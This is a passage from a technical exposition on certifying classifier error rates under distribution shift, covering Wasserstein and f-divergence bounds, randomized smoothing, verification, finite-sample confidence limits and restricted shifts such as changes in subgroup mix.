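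The multiplier γ is the adversary's penalty per unit of transport cost. The function φ_γ(z₀) is the highest loss reachable from z₀ after subtracting the penalty for moving there. It is never below ℓ(z₀), because staying at z₀ has zero transport cost. The term γr is the penalty for using the whole transport budget. A high γ keeps the adversary close to the test inputs but makes γr large.

As with f-divergences, any choice of the multiplier γ gives a valid upper bound. By the definition of φ_γ, every pair of inputs satisfies ℓ(z′) ≤ φ_γ(z) + γc(z′, z). Averaging this over the optimal transport plan from P to Q bounds the expected loss under Q by the average of φ_γ under P plus γ times the Wasserstein distance, which is at most r. The harder part of the theorem is that the best γ makes the upper bound equal to the worst-case expected loss.

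The f-divergence dual needed only the model's losses on inputs from P, but computing φ_γ requires finding the highest penalized loss over all possible inputs, including ones that nobody has collected. This search is hard when the model is a neural network, and the methods below get around the difficulty in different ways.

The worst case can also be infinite. Chu shows that this happens for linear regression with squared error at every positive radius of an order-1 ball. The adversary can move a tiny amount of probability a very long way, which uses the radius in proportion to the distance but raises the loss in proportion to the distance squared. The worst case stays finite with an order-2 ball or with any bounded loss, such as the 0-1 loss.

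### Test loss plus radius times slope

Suppose the loss never rises by more than L per unit of ground cost, which makes L its Lipschitz constant. At a price of γ = L no journey pays for itself, so φ_γ(z₀) is just ℓ(z₀), and the bound becomes

$$\sup_{W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+L\,r.$$

With an average loss of 0.05, a Lipschitz constant of 10 and a radius of 0.02, the worst case is at most 0.25. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) gives two conditions under which the order-1 bound is exact. The first is that the loss keeps increasing at its maximum rate however far the input moves, which is impossible for a bounded loss. The second is that the loss increases at that rate between some point where test inputs occur and another point at least a fixed distance away.

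For linear models, L is a norm of the weights. For neural networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, computing L exactly is NP-hard, as Weber and colleagues note. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change takes much less compute. This product is a valid upper bound, but it assumes that each layer's output changes in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. If each of 20 layers can stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 3,300, and a radius of 0.001 would then add 3.3 to the bound on the loss. The 0-1 loss has no finite L because it jumps.

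Researchers have recently tried several ways to improve on the product. Gokavarapu and colleagues take the constant from relaxations that network verifiers already compute, layer by layer, to enclose the network's possible outputs in a simpler shape.

Bai and colleagues, in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), replace L with a suitable average of the loss gradient's size at the test inputs. This average takes little compute and is usually much smaller than the Lipschitz product. Chu objects that it gives a first-order approximation, accurate only as the radius goes to zero, rather than a true upper bound. The loss can rise sharply a short distance from a test input even if its gradient there is small, so the estimate can help a developer compare models but cannot serve as a certificate.

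Chu's own alternative, from 2026, replaces the straight line Lr with a curve. It takes the most that the loss can rise when any one test input moves by at most t, as a function of t, and draws the lowest concave curve on or above that function. The worst-case risk exceeds the test loss by at most the height of this curve at r. The proof again uses the optimal transport plan. Moving an input a distance t raises the loss by at most the curve's height at t, and because the curve is concave, the average of these heights is at most the height at the average distance.

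Computing the exact curve is usually intractable for a deep network, so Chu derives a concave upper bound for each kind of layer and combines them. For example, the output of a sigmoid layer scaled to have a maximum slope of 1 can never change by more than 4. If the input changes by 20, the Lipschitz bound is 20 and Chu's is 4.0, but if the input changes by 0.1, the two bounds are almost identical. This limit matters in deep networks because the bounds on earlier layers may already be large. The method also covers layer normalization and attention, which are standard parts of language models. For ReLU and linear layers it gives exactly the Lipschitz value, so it doesn't improve the bound for a network made only of those layers.

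### Solving the inner search for smooth networks

Sinha and colleagues do the search for φ_γ directly, under conditions that make it easy. They fix the price γ instead of the radius and solve the penalty form of the problem:

$$\sup_{Q}\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\gamma\,W_c(Q,P)\}=\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(Z)].$$

Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L′ per unit moved, and the ground cost curves upwards at least as fast as half the squared distance. If γ is greater than L′, the downward curvature of the penalty outweighs any upward curvature of the loss, so the objective ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀) has a single peak, which gradient ascent from the test input will find.

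Suppose the loss at an input is 0.02 with slope 0.5, and the slope grows by 2 for every unit moved, so L′ = 2. A move of length s has a ground cost of s²/2. With a penalty of 7 per unit of ground cost, the net gain (the increase in loss minus the penalty) is 0.5s + s² − 3.5s², which peaks at s = 0.1 with a value of 0.025. That move has a ground cost of 0.005, so the bound at radius 0.005 is 0.02 + 0.025 + 7 × 0.005 = 0.08, which equals the loss at the new position. With a penalty of 1, the net gain grows without limit, so the method gives no bound.

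Sinha and colleagues obtain their radius the same way, by averaging the transport cost of the moves that gradient ascent finds. The certificate is exact for the test set at that radius, and the same γ gives a valid but looser bound at any other radius. The method is limited to small and moderate radii because γ must stay above L′.

The inner maximization has to be accurate, because stopping gradient ascent too early makes the computed φ_γ too low, and the result may no longer be a valid upper bound. In the f-divergence case, an inaccurate minimization only made the bound higher than necessary. Under the single-peak condition, the remaining gap is at most the squared length of the gradient at the stopping point divided by 2(γ − L′), so adding this amount to the computed φ_γ corrects for stopping early.

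The condition excludes ReLU networks, for which Sinha and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard. They recommend smooth activations instead. Even with smooth activations, they check the condition only approximately, by computing the curvature of the loss at each training example. In their experiment on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the condition held for 98% of the examples. The theory covers the remaining examples only if the condition holds for them too.

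The method also bounds a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, while the requirement in the running example concerns the error rate. Le and colleagues show that the cross-entropy of a wrong answer is at least ln 2, about 0.693. The worst-case error rate is therefore at most the worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.693. To certify an error rate of at most 5% this way, the worst-case cross-entropy must be no more than 0.035. A classifier that is always right with 97% confidence already has a cross-entropy of 0.030 before any shift.

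Le and colleagues also prove that the two losses can rank models in opposite orders at every positive radius. For example, a ten-class classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 11% on every input and splits the rest evenly is always right, but has a cross-entropy of 2.2. A classifier that always gives a wrong label 51% and the right one 49% has a cross-entropy of 0.71, so a developer choosing by worst-case cross-entropy would pick it over the first, even though it is always wrong.

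### Randomizing the input

Kumar and colleagues avoid both the search and the smoothness condition by changing the system they certify. The system adds random noise to each photograph before passing it to the classifier, and it needs only one noisy copy per photograph.

S(x) denotes the distribution of noisy copies of x. Suppose the total variation distance between S(x₁) and S(x₂) is at most ψ(d(x₁, x₂)), where d is the distance between the inputs and ψ is an increasing concave function. Then, by the theorem, the randomized classifier's accuracy under any Q within Wasserstein distance r of P differs from its accuracy under P by at most ψ(r).

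The proof has three steps. First, the chance of a correct answer on noisy copies of x₁ and x₂ differs by at most the total variation distance between S(x₁) and S(x₂), which is small when x₁ and x₂ are close. This holds for any classifier because a correct answer is an event. Second, the optimal transport plan pairs each input from P with one from Q that has the same label, and the accuracy gap is at most the average of ψ over these pairs. Third, because ψ is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds this average by ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(r).

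For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension and ordinary Euclidean distance,

$$\psi(r)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the error function from statistics. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, this is erf(0.0707), or about 8 percentage points. For small radii the loss is close to 0.4r/σ. The noise has in effect given the error rate a Lipschitz constant of 0.4/σ, which the tester knows before looking at the network.

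If the randomized classifier in the running example still errs on 1% of test inputs, its certificate at radius 0.1 is 9%, and the largest radius that keeps it within 5% is 0.05. Doubling σ doubles that radius if the error rate stays at 1%. But more noise makes the photographs harder to classify, and if the error rate under noise reaches 5% before any shift, no positive radius keeps the certificate within 5%. Kumar and colleagues therefore train their networks on noisy images, and they obtained non-vacuous certificates on CIFAR-10. Computing one from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

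The guarantee applies only to the randomized system, so a vendor who tests with noise but ships the original classifier has no certificate for the product. The randomized system may also give different answers for the same photograph, which some customers will not accept.

### Error rates and the nearest mistake

For the 0-1 loss without added noise, the worst case has a simple exact solution, which Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, work out. Let m(z) be the distance from z to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. It is zero if the classifier already gets z wrong. From z₀, the adversary can either stay put or travel to the nearest error, gaining 1 and paying γm(z₀). So φ_γ(z₀) is the larger of 0 and 1 − γm(z₀), and the duality formula becomes

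$$\sup_{W_c(Q,P)\le r}R_Q(h)=\inf_{\gamma>0}\big\{\gamma r+\mathbb{E}_P[\max(0,\,1-\gamma\,m(Z))]\big\}.$$

The adversary's best strategy is to move the correctly classified inputs nearest to an error first, then the next nearest, until it has used up the radius. Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of inputs, another 4% lie at distance 0.5 from an error, and the other 95% lie at distance 2. Moving the 4% uses 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, so a radius of 0.02 lets the adversary raise the error rate from 1% to 5%. The formula gives the same result at γ = 2, where the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.01 because only the existing errors contribute.

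A per-input budget of 0.02 would leave the error rate at 1%, because no correctly classified input is that close to an error. Under the average budget, the adversary leaves 96% of the inputs in place and moves the other 4% a distance of 0.5, which is 25 times the radius. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case error rate is 9%, since the additional 0.08 of budget moves another 4% of the inputs a distance of 2. At a radius of 8, the smallest possible distance to the night site, the adversary can move every input to an error and the bound is vacuous.

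Real inputs lie at varying distances from an error, so a small radius raises the error rate more than it would if the distances were all equal. If the 4% were spread evenly between distances 0 and 0.5, their average distance would be 0.25, and a radius of 0.01 would be enough to raise the error rate to 5%. A quarter of that radius, 0.0025, would raise it to 3%. The increase is proportional to the square root of the radius, so the error rate rises fastest when the radius is small.

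Hu and colleagues' objection to f-divergence balls does not apply to Wasserstein balls. Two classifiers that both err on 1% of test inputs can have very different worst-case error rates over a Wasserstein ball, because the inputs one classifies correctly may lie further from its errors. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that at very small radii, among the classifiers with the fewest mistakes on the data, the one with the greatest distance to an error has the lowest worst-case error. At larger radii, worst-case error depends on the average distance over a certain share of the inputs, the ones closest to an error. A Wasserstein certificate of this kind is therefore evidence about how the particular classifier handles shift, as well as about its test error.

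### Proofs and attacks bound the distance from opposite sides

Nobody knows m(z) exactly for a large network. Le and colleagues note that allocating the budget is easy once the distances are known, but that computing them exactly can be difficult for nonlinear classifiers. Of the two practical ways to estimate the distances, one overestimates them and the other underestimates them.

An adversarial attack searches for a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong. If it finds one at distance 0.6, the nearest error is at most 0.6 away and may be closer. Attacks can therefore overstate the distance and understate the worst-case error. Formal verification proves that no input within some distance of z changes the classifier's answer. If the proof succeeds at 0.25, the nearest error is at least 0.25 away. Using 0.25 as the distance never understates the worst-case error, so the result is a true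 upper bound.

Suppose a verifier proves distances of at least 0.25 for the 4% of vulnerable inputs and at least 1 for the rest. At a radius of 0.02, moving the 4% uses 0.01 of that budget, and the remaining 0.01 moves another 1% of the inputs. Adding the 1% already misclassified gives a certificate of 6%. An attack that finds errors at a distance of 0.6 for the 4%, and none closer than that for the rest, shows that the worst case is at least 1% + 0.02/0.6, or 4.3%. The true value of 5% lies between this lower bound and the certificate.

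A single verification run at one distance also gives a bound, though a weaker one. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) proves a result of this form for the trajectories of dynamical systems. It extends a guarantee against perturbations of a fixed size to a Wasserstein ball by adding a term that depends on the ratio of the Wasserstein radius to the perturbation size. For a classifier, if the average distance moved is at most r, then at most a share r/a of the probability can move further than a. If all but 1% of the inputs are provably safe up to a = 0.25, the worst-case error rate at radius 0.02 is at most 1% + 0.02/0.25, or 9%. Chu's concave curve gives the same 9% when it is computed from only that one distance. The curve is sensitive to outliers because it depends on the single most vulnerable input. One photograph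 in 10,000 at a distance of 0.01 from an error would make its bound vacuous at this radius, while the input-by-input calculation would hardly change.

Recent attacks show how much an average budget helps the adversary. Le and colleagues collected errors near each test image and used a linear program to decide how much probability to move to each one. They tested a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, which classifies 84.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They measured each change by its largest effect on any pixel value and set the radius to 8/255.

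| Limit on the changes | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 for every image | AutoAttack, a standard suite | 55.5% |
| Order-2 Wasserstein, radius 8/255 | Attack of Bai and colleagues | 46.7% |
| Order-2 Wasserstein, radius 8/255 | Le and colleagues | 25.2% |
| Order-1 Wasserstein, radius 8/255 | Le and colleagues | 12.9% |

The attack of Bai and colleagues moves all of each image's probability to a single new image. Evaluations that relied on it would have overstated this model's robustness by more than 20 points. A stronger attack may lower the accuracy further. The last row shows that no valid certificate at that radius can guarantee this model more than 12.9% accuracy on distributions around the same test images.

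Verification is still lacking for large networks because the problem is NP-hard in general and verifiers use relaxations that become loose or slow as networks grow. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the classifiers its method can verify are smaller than popular architectures such as ResNet. For larger networks, adding noise is the most practical way to get a true Wasserstein bound, but the bound then applies to the network with noise added, not the original.

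### What counts as a small change

All of these bounds depend on the ground cost, and Euclidean distance between pixel values, the obvious choice, is a poor measure of most changes a customer worries about. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. Brightening every one by 0.1 leaves the picture recognizable but moves the image by 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the bound at that radius allows a loss of almost 100 points.

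Kumar and colleagues instead measure distance in the parameters of a transformation. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue channels by 2 to the power of three parameters and then rescales the image. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest parameter vector that turns one into the other. Raising the red parameter by 0.1 strengthens red by about 7% before rescaling, and the distance is 0.1 however many pixels change. The system adds its noise to the same parameters, so the formula for ψ carries over, and σ = 0.5 again lowers the bound by about 8 points at radius 0.1. The method only works for transformations where a shift by θ₁ followed by a shift by θ₂ equals one shift by θ₁ + θ₂.

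Hue is a special case because shifting it rotates every colour around a circle, and noise that is uniform over the whole circle has the same distribution after any rotation. The certified accuracy is therefore the same at every radius. The full loss of accuracy is already present at radius zero, because the classifier has to recognize objects whose hue carries no information.

A distance based on colour shifts gives a narrower guarantee than pixel distance, because it is infinite between two images when no colour shift turns one into the other. If a new lens changes the colours and also blurs the picture, the distribution of its images would therefore lie outside the set at every radius, while under pixel distance it would lie inside at some finite radius. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distances of this kind may not suit more complicated changes, such as weather.

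The ground cost can also encode what the tester knows cannot change. Sinha and colleagues suggest an infinite ground cost for altering pixels outside a small region, to model an attacker who can tamper with only part of an image. Chu allows a finite ground cost for changing the label, so the set includes distributions with some labelling errors and the worst case is higher. In the running example, a ground cost of 1 for changing a label would put every input within 1 of an error, and the worst case at radius 0.1 would rise from 9% to 13%.

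Some changes to an image, such as a change in weather, cannot be written as a formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* represents them with a generative model, a network trained to produce altered versions of an image, and verifies the classifier against everything the model can produce within a set range. The proof covers only the changes in that range, and the paper warns that the conditions under which such models capture real shifts may not hold in practice.

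## Adding the uncertainty of a finite test set

The bounds so far assume that the tester knows the test distribution P exactly. In practice the tester has only n labelled cases, which form an empirical distribution with probability 1/n on each case. In the running example, n is 10,000 and the classifier gets 100 cases wrong, but its true error rate under P could be somewhat above 1%. A certificate therefore needs a confidence level as well as a radius. At 95% confidence, the procedure gives a bound that is too low for at most one test set in twenty.

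### A ball round the raw sample

Centring the ball on the empirical distribution instead of P fails for the Hellinger distance, as Weber and colleagues explain. A continuous distribution gives zero probability to any finite list of points, so its Hellinger distance from the sample is 1, the maximum. Its KL divergence from the sample is infinite. Therefore, a KL ball of any finite radius, or a Hellinger ball of radius below 1, contains no continuous distribution when it is centred on the sample, and it excludes P itself if P is continuous. Digital photographs are strictly finite in number, but a new photograph almost never matches a test photograph pixel for pixel, so the result is much the same.

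The problem is easiest to see when a classifier gets all 500 test photographs right. A KL ball round that sample contains only reweighted versions of the same 500 photographs, so the certified worst-case error is 0% at every radius. But a classifier with a true error rate of 0.6% would get all 500 right about one time in twenty, and its worst-case error over a KL ball of radius 0.1 centred on P is 6.6%.

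### Bounding the error rate first

For error rates, the repair is to keep P at the centre of the ball and bound the one fact about P that the worst-case formula uses, the error rate p. The Clopper-Pearson limit, the exact method introduced earlier, does this. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes it for k errors in n cases as a quantile of a beta distribution, where δ is the allowed failure probability, 5% for 95% confidence:

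$$\bar p=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(1-\delta;\;k+1,\;n-k).$$

For 100 errors in 10,000 cases, the upper confidence limit on the error rate is 1.18%. The tester puts 1.18% into the worst-case formula instead of 1%, which raises the certificate at Hellinger radius 0.1 from 5.7% to 6.1%.

This step is valid because the worst-case error rate never falls as p rises. Over an f-divergence ball, this worst case depends on the classifier only through p, so we can compare any classifier with one that makes all the same mistakes and some more. The second classifier's error rate is at least as high under every distribution in the ball, so its worst case is at least as high too. The certificate therefore holds whenever the true p is at or below the limit, which happens with at least 95% confidence.

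The only random event is whether the limit holds, and that does not depend on the radius. The tester can therefore use the same limit to compute certificates at every radius, and for all five kinds of ball, without lowering the 95% confidence. Choosing among classifiers does require a correction. If a developer tests 20 candidates on the same cases and certifies the best, the standard Bonferroni correction, one of the methods that *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) compares, divides δ by 20. This raises the limit for 100 errors to 1.31% and the Hellinger certificate to 6.4%.

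The limit also assumes that the cases are independent draws from P. Ten thousand video frames from a hundred scenes contain much less information than ten thousand separate photographs. The relevant n is the number of cases that the error rate is computed over. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* bounds the share of attacks that a safety filter misses, so if 200 out of 10,000 test prompts are attacks, n is 200.

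Many proofs use Hoeffding's inequality instead. It adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured error rate, which is 1.22 percentage points here, giving a limit of 2.22%. The margin is the same whether the measured rate is 1% or 50%, even though a rate near 1% varies much less between test sets than one near 50%. The table shows how much this looser limit matters once the shift is added.

| Ball and radius | p exactly 1% | Clopper-Pearson limit, 1.18% | Hoeffding limit, 2.22% |
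|---|---|---|---|
| KL, 0.1 | 8.1% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| Chi-squared, 0.1 | 4.1% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Hellinger, 0.1 | 5.7% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| Total variation, 0.05 | 6.0% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| Density ratio, 5 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 11.1% |

On the same test results, the classifier meets its 5% requirement for the chi-squared ball with the Clopper-Pearson limit but not with the Hoeffding limit. The density-ratio ball multiplies the sampling margin by its cap of 5, so a margin of 0.18 percentage points becomes 0.9.

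More test cases reduce the part of the certificate due to sampling but do not change the part due to distribution shift. In the next table, the measured error rate is fixed at 1% and the Hellinger radius at 0.1.

| Test cases | Errors | 95% limit on p | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.66% | 12.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.69% | 7.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.18% | 6.1% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.05% | 5.9% |
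| no limit | 1% | 1.00% | 5.7% |

No amount of testing can certify a worst-case error below 5% for this classifier at that radius, because a true error rate of exactly 1% already gives a worst case of 5.7%. To pass at this radius, a classifier needs a true error rate of at most 0.70%. Showing this at 95% confidence allows at most 56 errors in a test set of 10,000 cases, or 2 in a test set of 1,000. With fewer than about 425 cases, even zero errors is not enough.

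### Graded losses and Wasserstein balls

Clopper-Pearson works only for counts of right and wrong answers. For a graded loss between 0 and M, the theorem of Weber and colleagues uses the mean and the variance of the loss under P, so a tester has to bound both. Their Corollary 3.1 does this with two inequalities, each given half of the allowed failure probability. Write L̂ for the average loss in the sample and S for its standard deviation. With confidence 1 − δ, both of these hold:

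$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\le \hat L+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \sqrt{\mathbb{V}_P[\ell]}\le S+M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

The first is Hoeffding's inequality, and the second comes from Maurer and Pontil. The theorem's bound increases with both quantities as long as the radius is within the theorem's limit, so a tester can insert the upper limit for each.

For the running example, the mean is at most 2.36% and the standard deviation at most 0.127, compared with 0.0995 in the sample. At Hellinger radius 0.1 the certificate is 7.8%. This is slightly lower than the 8.2% from inserting the Hoeffding limit alone, because the separate variance bound is tighter than the variance that an error rate above 2% would allow. Clopper-Pearson gives a much lower 6.1% and is the better choice whenever the loss is 0 or 1.

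Weber and colleagues note that a sharper inequality, also from Maurer and Pontil, could replace Hoeffding's when the variance is low. In the running example, it would lower the limit on the mean to about 1.4% and the certificate to about 6.9%. The difference matters most for small test sets. Their experiments used 99% confidence and only 2,000 Yelp test reviews, for which the Hoeffding margin adds 3.6 points before accounting for any distribution shift.

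For Wasserstein balls, the noise method of Kumar and colleagues needs only the Clopper-Pearson step, because the allowance for shift does not depend on the data. They usually used 99.9% confidence. At that level, 1,000 errors in 100,000 noisy samples give an upper limit of 1.10% on the error rate, and adding the 8 percentage points for radius 0.1 gives 9.1%.

Without added noise, the worst-case error rate depends on how far each input lies from a mistake, so counting errors is not enough. But every value of the multiplier γ in the duality formula gives a valid bound. If the tester fixes γ before looking at the test cases, the bound is γr plus the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, and the tester can put an ordinary confidence limit on that average. In the earlier example at radius 0.02, with γ = 2, the quantity was 1 for each misclassified input and 0 for all others. The certificate is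 then 4% for γr plus a confidence limit of 1.18%, or about 5.2%, instead of 5%. The tester can also choose γ from data by using a separate set of cases.

### The radius that covers sampling error

Much of the optimization literature uses the radius itself to cover sampling error. A Wasserstein ball round the raw sample can contain continuous distributions, because probability can move from each test photograph to its neighbours. With a large enough radius εₙ, the ball contains P with, say, 95% confidence, and the worst case over the ball is then an upper bound on the loss under P. By the triangle inequality, a ball of radius r + εₙ round the sample contains every distribution within r of P with the same confidence, so the tester could add the two radii to cover both sampling error and shift.

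Both numbers are called the radius, but only εₙ shrinks as n grows. Gao (2020) notes in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that work motivated by distribution shift, including that of Sinha and colleagues, keeps the radius fixed as the sample grows.

How fast εₙ shrinks depends on the dimension d of the data. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that if P has enough finite moments, the expected order-1 distance between the sample and P is at most a constant times

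$$n^{-1/2}\ \ (d=1),\qquad n^{-1/2}\ln(1+n)\ \ (d=2),\qquad n^{-1/d}\ \ (d\ge 3).$$

They also bound the probability of a larger distance, which is what a tester needs for a confidence level.

The rate for high dimensions cannot be improved in general. Suppose P is uniform on a cube in d dimensions, divided into about n cells with sides proportional to n^(−1/d). With n sample points, there is a fixed chance that about half of the cells contain none. The probability in an empty cell must travel a distance comparable to the cell's side to reach a sample point, so the average distance traveled over all of P is of order n^(−1/d).

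A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. At that dimension the factor n^(−1/d) is 0.997 for 10,000 images, and reducing it to 0.5 takes about 10^925 images. Real photographs do not fill the whole pixel space, and Fournier and Guillin point out that convergence can be much faster for distributions concentrated on smaller sets. The tester would still have to show that P is such a distribution and find the constants in the bound, which depend on the dimension and on the tails of P.

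Even without the problem of dimension, covering P gives a loose bound on a single error rate. In the running example, the night photographs are a tenth of P and lie at least 20 away from the day photographs. In a sample of 10,000, the share of night photographs typically differs from 10% by about 0.24 percentage points. This difference alone puts the sample at least 0.048 from P on average, so εₙ has to be about that large or larger. In the earlier example, where 4% of inputs lay at distance 0.5 from an error and 95% at distance 2, a radius of 0.048 raises the worst-case error rate to 6.4% before allowing for any shift, while the Clopper-Pearson limit from the same test is 1.18%.

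### Covering the distribution or only the loss

The gap arises because, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) states, containing P is sufficient for a valid bound on the loss but not necessary. The paper adds that the smallest radius that keeps the bound valid often shrinks much faster than the radius needed to contain P, at a rate that doesn't worsen with dimension.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, found one such radius for problems that estimate a model's parameters. In linear regression, each distribution of data has its own best-fitting coefficients. They make the ball just large enough to contain, with 95% confidence, some distribution whose best-fitting coefficients are the true ones. P is one such distribution, but another may lie much closer to the sample, since it only has to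 satisfy the equations that define the best fit, one per coefficient. For fixed dimension, the resulting radius shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2).

They also work out the case of the square-root LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients, where the penalty weight is the square root of the radius. For 10,000 cases, their formula gives a weight of 0.119 with 3,072 input variables and 0.132 with ten times as many.

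The n^(−1/2) result of Blanchet and colleagues is asymptotic, so it holds only as n grows with the dimension fixed. Gao proved a finite-sample version for general losses under stated conditions. With a radius of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, the true loss of every model in a class is simultaneously at most its worst-case loss plus a remainder of order 1/n.

An example with a single Lipschitz loss shows why such a small radius is enough. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.2 and can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. With 10,000 test cases, the 95% margin on the average loss is about 0.0033. If the worst-case loss equals the test loss plus 10 times the radius, a radius of 0.00033 adds that margin.

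Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, distinguishes two radii. The distributional radius is the smallest one at which the ball contains P with the required confidence. The certificate radius is the smallest one at which the bound on the loss holds with that confidence. The bound holds whenever the ball contains P, so the certificate radius is never larger than the distributional radius. However, the certificate radius is specific to one loss and one decision problem, whereas a ball that contains P gives a valid bound for any loss.

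One of Guo's experiments simulated 4,000 investment problems with five assets and 25 observations each. It set the radius with the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate sampling error, and the radius averaged 0.029. The resulting ball never contained the true distribution, yet the bound on the cost held in every problem. The distances in this test are numerical approximations that were off by about 25% on average in a small check against exact values, but an error of that size is unlikely to explain a coverage rate of zero.

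The chi-squared ball behaves the same way. The worst case around a sample is the sample mean plus √(rV), where V is now the sample variance. At r = 0.00027 the formula gives 1.16% for the running example, which is the textbook approximate 95% limit on an error rate. The ball accounts for sampling error even though it contains no continuous distribution, because only the bound on the average has to be correct.

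### Why a sampling radius gives no protection against shift

A certificate radius may be too small for the ball to contain P, let alone a deployment distribution some distance from P. A distributional radius does cover P, but its calculation assumes that every case came from P and uses no information about the deployment site. The ball's allowance for shift is its radius minus the distance from the sample to P, and the tester does not know that distance.

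Reading a sampling radius as a tolerance for shift also makes small test sets look better. Under the n^(−1/2) rule, a developer with 100 test cases would report a radius ten times as large as a developer with 10,000, though neither knows more about the new site.

Guo also tested how a calibrated radius performs when conditions change. The method used earlier simulated tasks to set the radius so that the ball would contain the true distribution 95% of the time. The distances were again approximate. On new tasks similar to the earlier ones, the ball contained the true distribution 94.7% of the time. This coverage fell to 76.2% when an input variable took higher values than in any earlier task, and to 19.4% when the predictive model at the centre of the ball had the wrong form. In a separate sequence of 1,500 time steps with abrupt and gradual changes, coverage was 59.3% with a radius rule calibrated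 once. A method that kept adjusting the radius reached 94.9%, but it used observations that arrived after the changes.

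## Limiting which features of the data may shift

Unrestricted balls give pessimistic bounds because they include distributions in which only the model's mistakes become more common. Real sites seldom differ from a test set in that way. A site may have more night photographs or more speakers with one accent, which makes all such inputs more common, whether the model gets them right or wrong. A tester who can say which features may change can drop the implausible distributions from the ambiguity set, which lowers the bound without more test data.

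### Four kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs X and correct answers Y splits into two factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

Most named kinds of shift change one factor of the data distribution and keep the other fixed. A change in subgroup mix, for example, changes the share of each group but keeps the distribution of inputs and answers within each group fixed.

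| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The correct answer to each input | A new lens darkens every photograph |
| Label shift | How often each correct answer occurs | The inputs that go with each answer | More trucks and fewer cars |
| Conditional shift | The correct answer to a given input | The inputs, in the pure case | The customer now counts vans as trucks |
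| Change in subgroup mix | The share of each group | Inputs and answers within each group | More photographs at night |

These kinds of shift overlap. When every photograph has one correct answer, label shift is also a covariate shift, because it changes only how often each photograph occurs. A change in the share of night photographs is a covariate shift too, because the photograph shows the time of day. Restricting the ambiguity set to covariate shift, as Duchi and colleagues do, does not change the worst case for such photographs. Restricting it to label shift or subgroup mix helps much more, because a whole class or group then shares one weight, as in the remedy Hu and colleagues proposed.

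### From 50/50 to 80/20

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, gives an example of a changed mix of speakers. Developers design a German speech recognition system for equal numbers of male and female speakers, but in one setting 80% of the speakers are male. The draft treats the possible difference in performance as a robustness concern but gives no error rates for the example.

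Suppose the system makes errors on 1% of test recordings. The error rates for men and women must then average 1%, and the error rate in use is 0.8 times the men's rate plus 0.2 times the women's. The error rate in use is highest, at 1.6%, if all the errors are on male speakers, whose error rate is then 2%. If all the errors are on female speakers, the error rate in use is 0.4%.

The smallest unrestricted ball that contains the same shift gives a much higher figure under most distances. In the 80/20 setting, each male recording has weight 1.6 and each female recording has weight 0.4. Each radius used in the table is the divergence computed from these weights.

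| Distance | Radius that just contains the shift | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 | 1.6 × 1% = 1.6% |
| Chi-squared | 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.36 | 1% + √(0.36 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 7.0% |
| KL | 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193 | 11.9%, by numerical search |
| Hellinger | √(1 − √0.4 − √0.1) = 0.227 | sin²(0.100 + 0.322) = 16.8% |
| Total variation | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 1% + 30% = 31% |

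As with the night site, the four looser bounds allow weights that no recording reaches in the 80/20 setting. If the adversary must give all male recordings one weight and all female recordings another, each of the five balls contains exactly the mixes between 20% and 80% male, so all five bounds are 1.6%. With two groups of equal size, the choice of distance therefore doesn't affect the restricted bound, although it changed the unrestricted bound by a factor of twenty.

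For any number of groups, the change in error rate is the sum of each group's change in share times its error rate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data*, prove an inequality that bounds this sum. In the notation used here it reads

$$|R_Q(h)-R_P(h)|\ \le\ d_{TV}\,\big(\max_s R_s(h)-\min_s R_s(h)\big),$$

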